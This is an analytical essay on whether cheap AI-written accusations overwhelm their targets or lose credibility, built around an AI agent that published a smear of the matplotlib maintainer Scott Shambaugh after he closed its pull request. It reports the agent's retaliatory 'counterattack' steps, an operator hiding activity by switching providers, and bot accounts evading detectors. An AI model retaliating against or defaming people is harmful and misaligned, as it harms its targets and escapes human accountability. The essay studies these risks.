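# Do Cheap AI-Generated Accusations Overwhelm Their Targets or Lose Their Credibility?

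## What the dispute is about: accusers, targets and audiences

An accusation is a claim that a named person or organisation has done something wrong. To make one in public, an accuser used to have to find or invent the facts, write them up and get them in front of readers. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do the writing for almost nothing. AI agents, which are language models given tools such as a browser, a code repository or a blog, can also research a person and publish the result. People disagree about how this affects the targets and the credibility of accusations in general. A case from February 2026 illustrates most of these disagreements.

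### The Shambaugh case

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. Maintainers review the changes that outsiders propose, known as pull requests, and accept or close them. His first account of the affair, which the AI Incident Database reproduces as *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), begins by describing a surge of poor contributions from coding agents. The matplotlib team had responded by requiring a human who understands the change to vouch for any new code.

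On 10 February, by the date in NDTV's *AI bot tries to publicly shame developer after its code gets rejected*, an account named crabby-rathbun submitted a small speed improvement on GitHub, the site where the project keeps its code. Behind the account was "MJ Rathbun", an agent running on OpenClaw, free software with which people set an AI agent to work from their own computers, often with little supervision. Shambaugh closed the request. Quite apart from the rule about humans, the task bore the label "good first issue", which the project uses to keep easy jobs for newcomers who want to learn. Shambaugh had found this one himself, and writing it up had taken him longer than making the fix would have. (The team later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth having from anyone.)

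The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", and linked to it under the closed request. The agent accused Shambaugh of prejudice against AI contributors and attributed his decision to insecurity and a wish to protect his territory. It also used his own record against him, since the project had accepted a 25% speed-up from him and he had now rejected one that the agent measured at 36%. Shambaugh complained that the post ignored the context and presented invented details as fact.

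*Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), a second post from the same site, lists the steps of what it calls a "counterattack": search GitHub for everything the target had contributed, write the attack post, publish it, and link to it from the request. It concludes, among other lessons, that research is "weaponizable" and that blog posts create permanent documentation. By the post's account, it took two hours to go from submitting the code to publishing the attack.

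Shambaugh first replied in the GitHub thread. He explained the policy, offered the agent some grace, called a public accusation of prejudice a wholly inappropriate response to a closed request, and held whoever had deployed the agent responsible. He then spent hours that day drafting a long blog post. He wanted a strong counter-narrative in place early, as he explained in the third post of what became a series. The agent apologised in the thread and in a further post, but the attack stayed online and the agent went on submitting code to other projects.

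On Friday 13 February the technology site Ars Technica covered the affair and attributed to Shambaugh several sentences that he had never written or said. One of the article's two authors took the blame in a statement that appears in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. He said he had been ill and rushing, and had mistaken ChatGPT's paraphrase of Shambaugh's blog for the blog's own words. The site withdrew the article, and in Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) the editor-in-chief called the error a serious failure of the site's standards. The site later dismissed the reporter, according to Futurism's *Drawing Lines*. The invented sentences were bland remarks about autonomous systems and accused nobody. They mattered because a respected outlet had added false material about Shambaugh to the public record while reporting on somebody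 else's false material about him. Shambaugh complained that the retraction's vague wording had led some people to doubt the underlying story.

He nonetheless considered the Ars Technica episode an example of accountability working. The site had a reputation to protect, and the more than 1,300 people who commented on its statement knew whom to be unhappy with, whereas nobody yet knew who was running the agent.

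That person came forward anonymously within days. According to the operator, whose account Shambaugh published at length in his fourth post, the agent was a "social experiment" to see whether an AI could contribute to scientific software. The operator had told it to find and fix bugs, manage its own schedule and blog about its work. They switched it between models from several companies so that no one company could see everything it was doing. Their messages were mostly five or ten words long and often told the agent to answer people without asking first. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared, and said that when the agent reported the hostile reaction, they only told it to act more professionally. The operator did not explain why the agent then ran for six more days. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes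 the operator's conditional apology, which said they were sorry if the experiment had harmed Shambaugh.

### How far the agent acted on its own

Nobody has independently established how much of this the agent did unprompted. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* describes the episode as an allegation, and 404 Media, writing before the operator appeared, saw no way to rule out a human posing as an AI. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in a link post also headed *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, thought the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do by itself, but said it would be trivial to prompt one to do it.

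Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or review, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it or prompted it by hand in a chat session. He bases the first estimate partly on a log of the account's GitHub activity, which ran at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours; the attack appeared eight hours in. The research and the long posts also came too quickly for a person to have produced them manually, and the operator's prose, with its spelling mistakes and wandering argument, is very unlike the agent's. But the operator is anonymous, may have made up their whole story, and could send the agent messages throughout those 59 hours. The log is therefore strong evidence against a human doing the work by hand, but it does almost nothing to rule out a human order, since one short private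 message would not show up in it.

The operator also released the agent's "soul document", the plain-English file that defines an OpenClaw agent's personality. It described the agent as a programming "God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down when it was right, and not to be an asshole. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, with none of the elaborate tricks people usually need to get a model past its safety training. It is also unclear who wrote the combative lines, because the file includes an invitation for the agent to revise it, and the operator could not say when some of them were added.

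Shambaugh thinks the exact degree of autonomy matters to safety researchers but changes little for anyone else. One commenter on his blog objected that it matters a great deal, because a person who wanted the attack could use talk of autonomy to pass it off as an accident. The commenter has a point about blame. But this section is about the effort an accusation takes, and Shambaugh has a point there, because software did nearly all the work whether the operator sent a one-line order or none.

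### How readers took it

In his second post, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen online sided with the agent. This generally happened where someone had linked directly to the agent's post, and less where people had read his own account or the full GitHub thread. He did not think these commenters were foolish. He wrote that the agent's post was well made and emotionally compelling, and that nobody has time to dig into every claim they read.

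The figure is weak evidence because it is one target's informal count. Shambaugh published no tally, and he saw only the comments that reached him. The pattern with the links is suggestive, but people who chose to share the agent's version may already have been inclined to agree with it. It is also unclear what siding with the agent meant. Some commenters may have believed that Shambaugh was insecure and prejudiced, while others may only have thought that a project should judge code on its merits. One reader of his blog, for instance, argued that he could have avoided the drama by rejecting the code on performance grounds and leaving the submitter's identity out of it. The estimate is a share of comments, although The Decoder later reported it as a share of the people commenting.

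Shambaugh's own assessment also changed. He called the attack ineffectual in his first post and effective in his second, and by the third he thought his counter-narrative had worked, for now.

### The rival claims and their terms

Some argue that in cases like this, easily made accusations will overwhelm their targets, because answering an accusation takes far more effort than making one. Others argue that readers will stop believing accusations that anyone can produce for free, so even a large number of them will do little damage. Shambaugh's figure, that a quarter of comments sided with the agent, can support either view, depending on whether one looks at those comments or at the rest.

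If the second claim is right and readers learn to disbelieve accusations, they might disbelieve true ones too. That would hurt honest accusers, such as an employee reporting a real fraud or a customer with a fair complaint.

An *accusation* here may be true or false, and its *target* is the person or organisation it names. A *smear* is a false or misleading accusation that damages its target's reputation, and it can contain a good deal of truth. Shambaugh did close the request because an AI agent submitted it, and he had worked on similar speed improvements himself. The post was misleading because it left out the reason for the rule and attributed motives to him for which the agent had no evidence. An *honest accuser* has good grounds to believe the accusation but may still be wrong.

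A *gatekeeper* is someone who must decide whether to act on an accusation: an employer, an editor, a regulator, an investigator. (Shambaugh and the agent both used the word differently, for the power to admit or refuse code.)

The *cost asymmetry* is the gap between the effort of making an accusation and the effort of refuting it. Shambaugh called it the "bullshit asymmetry principle", better known as Brandolini's law, the adage that refuting nonsense takes about ten times the effort of producing it. *Discounting* means giving an accusation less belief because accusations of its kind are often false or can be made without effort or risk. How much discounting makes sense depends in part on the *false-accusation rate*, the probability that an innocent person will be accused. An accuser can try to overcome discounting with a *costly signal*, something an honest accuser can supply more easily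 than a false one, such as checkable evidence or a real name exposed to penalties for lying. The agent did not sign its posts with the name of anyone who could be held accountable, but it did point to the GitHub thread, which any reader could open.

### Who reads an accusation, and how it hurts

Different readers have different reasons to check an accusation, so whether they will believe it should be considered separately for each group. Casual readers see the claim in a search result or a feed, form an impression and move on. Shambaugh hoped that anyone who googled his name and found the post would ask him about it or click through to GitHub, but some of the comments he saw suggest that some people did neither. Gatekeepers have more time to investigate and more at stake, since they can punish an innocent person or ignore a real offence.

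A third audience is software that summarises web pages for someone else, such as chatbots and search assistants. Shambaugh wondered whether ChatGPT would find the post and report that he was a prejudiced hypocrite if the personnel department at his next job asked it to review his application. He later put the affair to several chatbots, and often their safety filters ended the conversation. He attributed this to caution about a sensitive subject. Two commenters offered another explanation for the refusals by Anthropic's model Claude, saying that people had posted a string of text that makes Claude stop across the agent's GitHub pages. Under either explanation, the refusals are weak evidence of what a hiring tool would have reported.

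These audiences also pass information to one another. In the Ars Technica episode, a chatbot paraphrased the target, a reporter mistook the paraphrase for a quotation, and casual readers saw it backed by the authority of a publication whose written policy reflected the risks of relying on AI tools.

An accusation can harm its target in three ways. The first and plainest is that somebody believes it and acts on it, as when an employer passes over an applicant. The second is the work of answering it, which the target may have to do even if nobody is persuaded. Shambaugh wrote four long posts, talked to several reporters and asked a news site to correct quotes he never gave, over one rejected code change. He pointed out that he was unusually well prepared. He knew from the start that the author was an AI agent and not an obsessive human who might come after him, he understood the software, he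 had already removed his personal details from data brokers, and he had the time.

The remaining kind is fear of being accused, which can change people's decisions before anyone publishes an accusation. Shambaugh asked how many people would send money to a stranger to keep a fabricated charge from reaching their families. Any maintainer who has read about his case and now has to close an agent's pull request faces a milder form of the same pressure. Shambaugh did not give in, but another maintainer might accept the code to avoid a post like the one about him.

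## The case that cheap accusations overwhelm their targets

The case starts from Brandolini's law, the claim that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. Alberto Brandolini, an Italian programmer, posted it on Twitter in January 2013. He had been reading Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* and had then watched a television talk show with the former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi and the journalist Marco Travaglio. The line became popular the next year, when someone tweeted a photograph of a talk in which he had presented it.

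Brandolini had measured nothing, and the complaint is much older than he is. In 1845 the French economist Frédéric Bastiat complained that his opponents could state a half-truth in a few words, while he needed long, dry dissertations to show what they had left out. In real cases, the ratio can also be far above or below ten. Jeff Yates, a journalist who covers disinformation for Radio-Canada, once spent three days checking a Covid video that had taken its maker 15 minutes, which at eight hours a day is nearly a hundred to one. Mathematicians, however, can often dismiss a bad proof in far less time than its author spent on it. People also remember the nonsense that took days to refute and forget the much larger amount that nobody believed or bothered to answer.

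So we can't use the law to predict how much work a given accusation will take to refute. The case against cheap accusations depends on a weaker claim, that answering one usually takes the target much more work than making it takes the accuser, and there are fairly specific reasons to think this is true.

### Why answering costs more

Suppose someone writes that a building contractor bribes inspectors to pass bad work. The accusation takes one sentence, but to refute it the contractor has to show that he never bribed any inspector on any job. If the accuser names a date and a site, the contractor may be able to produce a document that settles the matter, but a vague accusation gives him nothing definite to disprove. Accusations about motive are even harder to refute. No record could show that Shambaugh did not feel insecure when he closed the agent's pull request. A court would make the accuser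 prove the claim, but people scrolling through a feed can believe it without proof.

The contractor then has to find invoices and emails, ask former colleagues what they remember, and perhaps pay a lawyer to read his statement before he publishes it. He may not be free to release some of the records that would clear him, because they concern clients or staff. The accuser needs no records unless somebody presses for evidence.

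One answer may not be enough. If a second post places the bribes in another town, the contractor's account of the first town does not answer it. He also has to keep his answers consistent, because any discrepancy will look like a lie, while an anonymous accuser can drop one story and start another.

The contractor still has to reach the people who saw the accusation. *The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) points out that many institutions have relied on a rebuttal reaching the same audience as the false claim. That fails when an attacker writes different messages for different small groups. Each group may never see what the others were told, and a correction may miss the people who most need it. The contractor may not know what people are reading about him in a neighbourhood group he is not in.

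Answering an accusation can also prompt another one. In *AI and Brandolini's Hell Loop*, the software engineer Phil Calcado describes this happening at work. When colleagues who knew little about a project criticised his plans, he used to ask for their reasoning and references. Most gave up, because the research was more trouble than the opinion was worth to them. Now they can paste his questions into a chatbot and tell it to defend their point. The result is long and plausible, so he has to read it carefully to find the mistakes. If he lists them, his colleagues can paste that list into the chatbot too. Calcado is reporting his own experience of office disagreements, but an anonymous accuser would have even less reason to stop than colleagues who are identifiable and answer to managers.

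Readers also need time to check an accusation. If, hypothetically, 5,000 people saw one and each needed ten minutes to check it, they would spend more than 800 hours in total. Most will not spend ten minutes learning the truth about a stranger. Shambaugh made much the same point in defence of the commenters who had sided with the agent against him.

Some readers do not check even when checking is easy. Mother Jones' *AI Fakes Spread Disinformation. Is the Distrust They Create Even Worse?* (2026) takes as its main example a set of AI-generated photographs of Ilhan Omar, a member of Congress, smiling beside a man who had sprayed her with vinegar at a public meeting. The pictures supported a false claim that she had staged the attack. One was a crude alteration of a photograph from Facebook and was extremely easy to trace. Yet under one politician's post of a fake, most commenters took it for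 real, a few said it was AI-generated, and others were unsure and asked where it came from. People who follow that politician were probably ready to think badly of Omar, so the thread is poor evidence about readers in general, but it does suggest that making checks easier achieves little if readers don't want to check.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an accuser spends $100 to produce 1,000 accusations at 10 cents each. The target needs two hours to answer each one, or 2,000 hours in total, which is about a working year. If the target's time is worth $30 an hour, the answers cost $60,000, or 600 times what the accuser spent. To match the accuser's 10 cents per accusation, the target would have to answer each one in 12 seconds.

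That ratio would be the same for a single accusation, $60 against 10 cents. The number of accusations matters because a person's time is limited. Someone with 100 hours to spare can answer 50 accusations, which would have been enough for almost anyone who has had to defend their reputation in the past, but here would leave 950 unanswered.

The exact price of an accusation hardly affects the result. In The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms*, the co-founder of an AI advertising company estimates that a post from one of these fake political personalities probably costs $1 to $3. At $3 each, the accuser would spend $3,000 on 1,000 accusations, and the target would still need 2,000 hours.

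Human labour was never very expensive either. Renée DiResta's *The Supply of Disinformation Will Soon Be Infinite* (2020) mentions China's "50-cent party", commenters nicknamed for what the authorities were said to pay them per post. At that rate, half a yuan each, 1,000 comments would cost 500 yuan, or roughly $70. But the rate paid for a line or two in support of the government, not for someone to spend an afternoon reading about a stranger and then write a persuasive attack. The second kind of work is what has become so much cheaper.

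The weakest part of the example is its assumption that every accusation needs its own two-hour answer. If the accuser posts the same accusation 1,000 times, the target can write one reply and link to it each time, which would take perhaps a few days in total. Answering them all would take close to a year only if the accusations differed from one another.

### What AI adds besides a lower price

Language models make that variation easy. Ferrara notes that an attacker can produce thousands of versions of a message and test which ones people find credible. A campaign can also keep pushing one story without obviously repeating its wording, and *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026) warns that this weakens detection methods that look for duplicates.

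Investigators used to depend on such repetition. DiResta, who studied influence campaigns at the Stanford Internet Observatory, describes the case of "Alice Donovan", a freelance writer published on the left-leaning site CounterPunch. After a reporter told the site's editor that the FBI suspected Russian military intelligence had invented Donovan, the editors checked her work and found that she had plagiarised some of it. Researchers caught other campaigns because their accounts kept using the same phrases. DiResta expected AI to remove these clues, and there is some evidence that it has. In *AI Bots Are Swamping Social Media, Threatening Democracy*, Filippo Menczer describes how he and his colleagues found more than a thousand AI-driven accounts on Twitter in mid-2023 because the operators had carelessly left some of ChatGPT's refusal messages in the posts. Automated detectors, including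 the team's own, could not tell the accounts from real people's. These accounts were promoting cryptocurrency scams, but accounts that make accusations could be disguised in the same way.

Variation may also make an accusation more believable. Fifty accounts that make the same accusation in different words look like fifty witnesses, and a reader who would ignore one stranger may take fifty seriously. Attackers can also fake a particular witness. In October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Russia-Linked AI Fakes Steal Real Americans' Identities To Target Democratic Senate Candidates* (2026), a fake newscast attributed allegations against Sherrod Brown, a Senate candidate in Ohio, to a real former intern of his. She told the Associated Press that the claims were completely false. In another video, a man who claimed to be a former student of the Texas candidate James Talarico made what looked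 like a personal confession. Brown could point to his former intern's denial, but Talarico had to answer a man who may not exist. X removed the original posts, but copies were still circulating a week after the Talarico video appeared.

AI also makes it faster and easier to research an individual. Finding something damaging in an ordinary person's past used to take hours, and few people had an enemy who would bother. Shambaugh observes that such targeted defamation mostly happened to public figures. An agent can read years of someone's public work in minutes and build its accusation around true details, as one did with Shambaugh's contributions to matplotlib. The true details make a reply harder to write, because the target has to admit part of the accusation and then explain why the rest does not follow.

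An agent can also keep up an attack for longer than a person can. A person with a grudge has to sleep and go to work, and usually loses interest eventually, but an agent can check every day whether its target has replied and publish a response each time. This is Calcado's loop without anyone having to paste the target's answers into a chatbot.

The accuser may also be impossible to find. Anyone who signs a false accusation risks a lawsuit and their own reputation, and the target can complain to the accuser's employer or ask the accuser to take it down. Shambaugh wrote that agents can now harass people with "zero traceability" to whoever runs them. He argued that hiring, journalism and the law all rest on the assumption that reputations are hard to destroy and that each action can be traced to a person. An agent can apologise, as the one that accused him did, but it has no reputation or job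 to lose if it carries on. Anonymity does not depend on AI. In *Information wars*, Dinneen (2026) investigates factions that run smear campaigns for cash through "pink slime", websites that pass themselves off as local news.

Shambaugh's most quoted warning is that one malicious person, who could previously ruin a few lives at a time, can now affect thousands by using a hundred agents to gather information, add false details and publish the results. It is plausible that agents could produce that many attacks. At two hours per attack, the pace of the agent in his case, a hundred agents working day and night would publish 1,200 a day. But he was extrapolating from one agent and one attack, and thousands would be affected only if people read the posts or the targets feared that they would.

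### Flooding as a way to silence people

The idea that a large volume of speech can silence someone is older than chatbots. *The Russian "Firehose of Falsehood" Propaganda Model* (Paul and Matthews, 2016), a report for the American research organisation RAND, described propaganda that came quickly, in great volume and through many channels, with no regard for truth or consistency. According to RAND's *Beyond the Headlines* (2016), an account of a talk by Christopher Paul, after Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 was shot down over Ukraine, propagandists put out many competing theories and accusations to see which would catch on. Paul said that volume was associated with persuasiveness, and that people find it hard to change their minds once they have accepted something.

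In a passage quoted by the website Truth or Fiction, the report warned that "retractions and refutations are seldom effective" against such a campaign and advised readers not to fight a firehose with "the squirt gun of truth". Paul preferred to give audiences good information before the falsehoods arrived. A government may be able to do that when it knows what its opponents are likely to claim, but the contractor cannot warn his customers about a bribery story before someone invents it.

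In *Is the First Amendment Obsolete?*, the legal scholar Tim Wu (2018) argued that a large volume of speech could work as censorship. American free-speech law took shape in the early twentieth century, when few people could publish and judges assumed that listeners had time to hear them. It therefore protects speakers from the government. Since then speech has become abundant and attention scarce, so someone can suppress critics by overwhelming their audience's attention while leaving them free to speak. Wu called this flooding, or "reverse censorship", and thought it could be just as effective as traditional censorship. He also described a related tactic, in which many abusive accounts harass critics until they hesitate to write.

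Wu's examples support different parts of the argument. He cites research that found the Chinese government fabricated about 448 million social media comments a year, but most of these praised the country or changed the subject, which drowned people out rather than accusing them. His example from Turkey is closer to a flood of accusations. He quotes the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who found that critics of the Turkish government faced an enormous increase in challenges to their credibility, from reasonable questions to plainly false accusations. These challenges came through the same channels, and used the same methods, that a protest movement might have used to expose official lies. By her account, the aim was to confuse people until they gave up trying to work out what was true.

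Wu also gives two examples of people who were targeted. The writer Lindy West faced so much abuse whenever she published something controversial that she left Twitter and then all other social media. Rosa Brooks, a law professor, wrote a column critical of President Trump in 2017. Strangers accused her of treason and sedition, and some of them wrote to or phoned her dean, her university president and the think tank where she was a fellow. But Brooks later described the experience in print, so the campaign had not silenced her. Both women also received threats and obscene insults, which can frighten a person in ways that an accusation of misconduct may not. The two cases show that a flood of hostile messages can drive someone out of a public forum, but not how often it does or how much of the effect accusations alone would have had.

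All these campaigns needed people to write the material. In a 2018 case in South Korea that DiResta describes, a popular blogger's operation used human commenters and a program to post and promote comments critical of one politician. Police counted about 20,000 manipulated comments on 675 news articles in two days. When DiResta published her essay in September 2020, only a limited number of users had access to GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. She predicted that people far less sophisticated than the Russian government would soon be able to automatically generate an essentially infinite supply of such material from untraceable sources.

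DiResta was largely right about production. The operator in Shambaugh's case was one person with free software and access to commercial models. But she also reported on a fake news outlet run by the same Russian agents who ran "Alice Donovan", and very few of its articles reached a mass audience. She thought the campaign could still serve its purpose by creating confusion about who was saying what.

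### Why an innocent target might say nothing

Companies and officials sometimes sue critics they have little hope of beating in court, because the cost of a defence may be enough to make a critic stop. Americans call this a SLAPP suit, short for "strategic lawsuit against public participation". Mother Jones suggests that AI fakes can act as "strategic memes against public participation". Dmytro Iarovyi, who studies disinformation at the Kyiv School of Economics, told the magazine that one of the major tasks of disinformation today is to leave people tired and passive rather than to persuade them. An accuser with that aim can succeed by making the argument exhausting, even without winning it.

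A target who sees this may decide not to answer, even if they have done nothing wrong. Take the 1,000 accusations again, and suppose (these numbers are invented too) that each one does $20 of harm on average if it goes unanswered, mostly in lost work. An answer that removes half of that harm saves $10 and costs $60 of the target's time. Even if being innocent helped the target convince every reader, each answer would save only $20 and still cost $60. The target does better to ignore all 1,000 accusations and put up with $20,000 of harm.

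Answering can also make matters worse. A reply may bring the accusation to people who had never heard of it, a version of what Wu calls the Streisand effect. The name comes from the singer whose lawyer tried to suppress photographs of her home, which led hundreds of thousands of people to download them. Wu doubts this happens as often as people suppose. A reply also shows an attacker which accusation hurt, and gives an agent new text to respond to. Calcado tried to correct his colleagues' chatbot arguments point by point, then concluded that it was best to stop engaging. Shambaugh instead wrote a long reply, which was reasonable for someone with one attack to answer and several free days.

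Staying silent also hurts the target, because some readers will take it for an admission. A guilty target may keep quiet for the same reasons as an innocent one, so readers have no good way to tell them apart. Some people will try to avoid the problem by giving up whatever attracts accusations, such as political journalism or, in Shambaugh's field, reviewing code from strangers.

The calculation depends heavily on the $20 estimate of harm. An accusation that threatened to cost the contractor a $50,000 job would be well worth a two-hour answer. If customers ignored claims that anyone could produce for 10 cents, the contractor could leave all 1,000 accusations unanswered and lose almost nothing.

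## The case that abundant accusations stop being believed

The purest version of this idea comes from Neal Stephenson's novel *Fall; or, Dodge in Hell* (2019). An Australian woman called Maeve is standing next to Corvallis, a fairly well-known computer engineer, when the American president names him on national television. Strangers online start to speculate about her, and within a week somebody has published her private details. Bots run by Corvallis's friend Pluto count more than 73,000 different defamatory statements about her. Pluto offers to help by releasing more bots to defame her on a far larger scale.

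Reason's *What If Widespread Disinformation Is the Solution to Fake News?*, which takes the scheme seriously, quotes Pluto's reasoning. If most of the abuse called Maeve one particular thing, casual readers would come to believe it. His bots will therefore spread their attacks evenly over every insult he can find, including many contradictory ones, until even the most credulous reader doubts them all. He wants to announce the campaign and publish statistics on its progress, and Maeve can give interviews about it if she likes. She has to promise not to sue him, because the bots' statements will be slanderous. He tells her that after the campaign, nobody in their right mind will believe anything bad the internet has ever said about her.

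The essay's writer had once described a similar idea, a "libel service", to a law professor. Customers would pay the service to defame them at random, and could then answer any nasty comment by saying that it probably came from the service. The writer had heard the idea from Eric Hughes in the mid-1990s. Hughes was a founder of the cypherpunks, a group of programmers who campaigned for encryption and privacy. Stephenson, who knew the group well, told the writer that he associated the idea with Matt Blaze and his "Encyclopedia Disinformatica", an imaginary reference work that would mix false entries with true ones to teach readers to check everything.

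The law professor was sceptical and asked why anyone would want lies told about them. A bigger problem may be that people with something to hide would gain the most from a libel service, because it would let them dismiss true accusations as well as false ones. Once readers realised this, they might treat hiring one as a sign of guilt. Maeve avoids this problem because strangers had defamed her 73,000 times before she hired anybody.

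Pluto also gives his tools away, with an interface anyone can use. Reason reports that most people in the novel then learn to read more critically, while a stubborn minority keep choosing stories that suit their beliefs. Alejandro Tamez and Travis Loof, in the Journal of Science Fiction's *Special Issue on Cyberspace and Digital Technology* (2026), describe a less happy side of the result, in which bots produce most of what appears online and people who can afford it pay editors to pick out what is worth reading.

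None of this is evidence, because a novelist can make any scheme work. But Pluto's plan does show what conditions the idea depends on. People reading about Maeve know that a flood of false accusations is under way, who is behind it, and that it all comes from one place. In an ordinary smear campaign, readers may know none of this.

### How far belief should fall

Without an announcement like Pluto's, readers have to work out for themselves how much to discount. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the answer:

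belief = pa / (pa + (1 − p)f)

Here *p* is the share of people who are guilty, *a* is the chance that a guilty person is accused, and *f* is the false-accusation rate, the chance that an innocent person is accused. The numerator is the share of people who are guilty and accused, and the denominator is the share who are accused, guilty or not.

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 building contractors, 5% bribe inspectors, and 60% of those who do face an accusation. The table shows what happens as false accusations become more common.

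| False-accusation rate | Guilty contractors accused | Innocent contractors accused | Chance that an accused contractor is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 95 | 76% |
| 20% | 300 | 1,900 | 14% |
| 60% | 300 | 5,700 | 5% |

When only 1% of innocent contractors face an accusation, customers have good reason to avoid anyone who does. When 20% of innocent contractors face one, most accused contractors are innocent. When 60% do, the innocent are as likely to be accused as the guilty, so an accusation should not change what customers think of a contractor.

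Discounting can at most make an accusation worthless, which does not clear the target. Readers keep the opinion they started with, and that may be a bad one. Suppose some customers already think that half of all contractors pay bribes. If the false-accusation rate is 20%, the formula puts their belief that a contractor pays bribes at 75% after one accusation, compared with 14% for customers who started at 5%. Both groups have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, so the stubborn minority in Stephenson's novel may include some people whose only difference is that they started with a low opinion of the target. Discounting protects targets least among readers who already dislike them, and an accuser will often aim at those readers first.

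Under the same formula, a higher volume of accusations does not by itself make each one less believable. Credibility depends on how much more likely a guilty person is to be accused than an innocent one (60 times as likely in the first row of the table, three times in the second). If the share of guilty people who are accused rises from 30% to 60%, and the share of innocent people from 10% to 20%, accusations double but each one is as believable as before. So the argument works only if cheap writing tools increase false accusations by a larger proportion than true ones.

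There is some reason to think AI helps false accusers more than honest ones. An employee who has seen the bribes already has the facts, so software saves them less work than it saves someone inventing a bribery story. However, it also helps employees who have the facts but write badly or have no time. The formula does not determine which effect is larger.

Another reason to expect heavy discounting is that accusers respond to what readers believe. Suppose (the figures are invented) that someone with a grudge would pay $20 to convince a contractor's customers completely, and proportionately less to convince them partly. If an accusation costs $10 to produce, it is worth making only if it will raise belief by at least 50 percentage points. At 10 cents, half a point is enough. Such people will therefore keep making false accusations until another one would barely change what anyone believes,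 and the cheaper accusations are, the less readers will believe them by the time these people stop. Accusers who simply enjoy accusing will continue even after that point.

### What a penalty for lying does to trust

In *The Case Against Expanding Defamation Law*, law professors Arbel and Mungan (2019) apply this kind of reasoning to the law that makes people pay for false statements about others. They argue that under a stricter law, readers who know that lying is expensive will be readier to believe the accusations they still hear. Lawyers usually assume that a stricter law protects reputations better because it deters lies, but Arbel and Mungan object that this leaves out the effect on readers.

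Their example has 100 restaurants that all claim to meet some standard, such as using only organic ingredients, but only 80 do. One patron is on the way to each restaurant and will eat there if the risk that it falls short is no more than 40%. Each patron meets a former employee of the restaurant who knows the truth. Sixty of these employees are honest, 20 would get a little satisfaction from running down their old employer, and 20 are bitter and would get a lot.

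With no defamation law, the 40 employees with a grudge all give bad reviews, whether or not the restaurant is bad. Honest employees give bad reviews only to bad restaurants, which adds another 12. Only 20 of these 52 reviews are true, because only 20 restaurants are bad, so a restaurant with a bad review has a 38% chance of being bad. That is below the patrons' 40% threshold, so they ignore the reviews and every good restaurant keeps its customer.

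Now a strict law comes in. It frightens the mildly resentful employees into telling the truth about good restaurants, but the bitter ones lie anyway. Bad reviews fall from 52 to 36, and 20 of these are still true, so the chance that a restaurant with a bad review really is bad rises to just over 55%. Patrons now stay away from all 36. The law has cut the number of lies from 32 to 16, yet 16 good restaurants lose a customer that they would have kept with no law at all. (A later passage in the article counts 24 surviving lies, but 20 true reviews out of 36 leave 16.)

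Arbel and Mungan write that without the law, "lies are drowned out by their own noise." They describe a "seesaw dynamic" in which each lie does more harm as lies become fewer.

Someone who sets an untraceable AI agent on a stranger does almost no work and runs almost no risk of a lawsuit, so they are in much the same position as the employees in the world without defamation law. On this model, false accusations should become more common and readers should trust all accusations less, even though the law has not changed.

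Hemel and Porat (2019), in *Free Speech and Cheap Talk*, independently reached a similar result. They call the gain in credibility that comes with legal liability a "warming effect", and agree that a law more favourable to plaintiffs may leave victims of defamation worse off. They also consider letting victims or speakers choose how strict a law should apply to them. Maeve's promise not to sue is a crude version of this, since everyone then knows that people can lie about her without being sued. Arbel (2023), in *The Credibility Effect*, found in a laboratory experiment that defamation law made people more trusting of media reports, which gives the basic mechanism some support.

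### How much risk the audience will take

The restaurant result depends heavily on the assumption that patrons will accept a risk of up to 40%. Arbel and Mungan point out that a limit of 50% would give the same result, and that patrons who would accept a risk of 80% would ignore bad reviews with or without the law. They do not work through a lower limit, which reverses the result. Patrons who will accept no more than a 30% risk avoid every restaurant with a bad review, with or without the law. In that case, 32 good restaurants lose a customer when there is no law, and only 16 do under the strict law.

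Abundant false accusations protect the innocent only when the audience can tolerate a fair amount of doubt. People choosing a restaurant often can. A parent who hears that a childminder has hurt a child will probably look for someone else, even if they think the story is most likely false. Arbel and Mungan acknowledge in a footnote that higher stakes might make lies harder to shake off, and the most damaging accusations tend to be high-stakes ones.

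Real audiences may not have a single cut-off. If each contractor in the earlier example loses one customer for every percentage point by which an accusation raises belief in his guilt, then at a false-accusation rate of 1%, the 95 innocent contractors who face accusations lose about 71 customers each, or roughly 6,700 in total. At 20%, 1,900 innocent contractors face accusations and lose only eight or nine customers each, but the total is about 16,400. At 60%, nobody loses any. As the rate rises, each false accusation does less harm, but there are so many more of them that the total harm to innocent people keeps growing well past the 1% rate before it falls.

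If customers left only when they thought a contractor was more likely guilty than not, all 95 innocent contractors would lose their customers when the rate was 1%, and none would when it was 20%. People who expect disbelief to protect the targets of easily produced accusations are in effect assuming either that audiences behave more like this or that accusations will become so numerous that they are no evidence of guilt. A moderately large number of accusations could leave innocent people worse off as a group than they were when accusations were rare and believed.

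### Why very strict penalties also make speech unreliable

Arbel and Mungan argue against both punishing lies so severely that nobody tells them and leaving lies unpunished for readers to judge. They do so in more mathematical papers about "Bayesian audiences", meaning readers who use the rule above and take the strictness of the law into account. *Regulating Speech with Bayesian Audiences* (2019) argues that lax law makes speech largely unreliable because it fails to deter frivolous accusations, and that strict law does so because it deters true ones.

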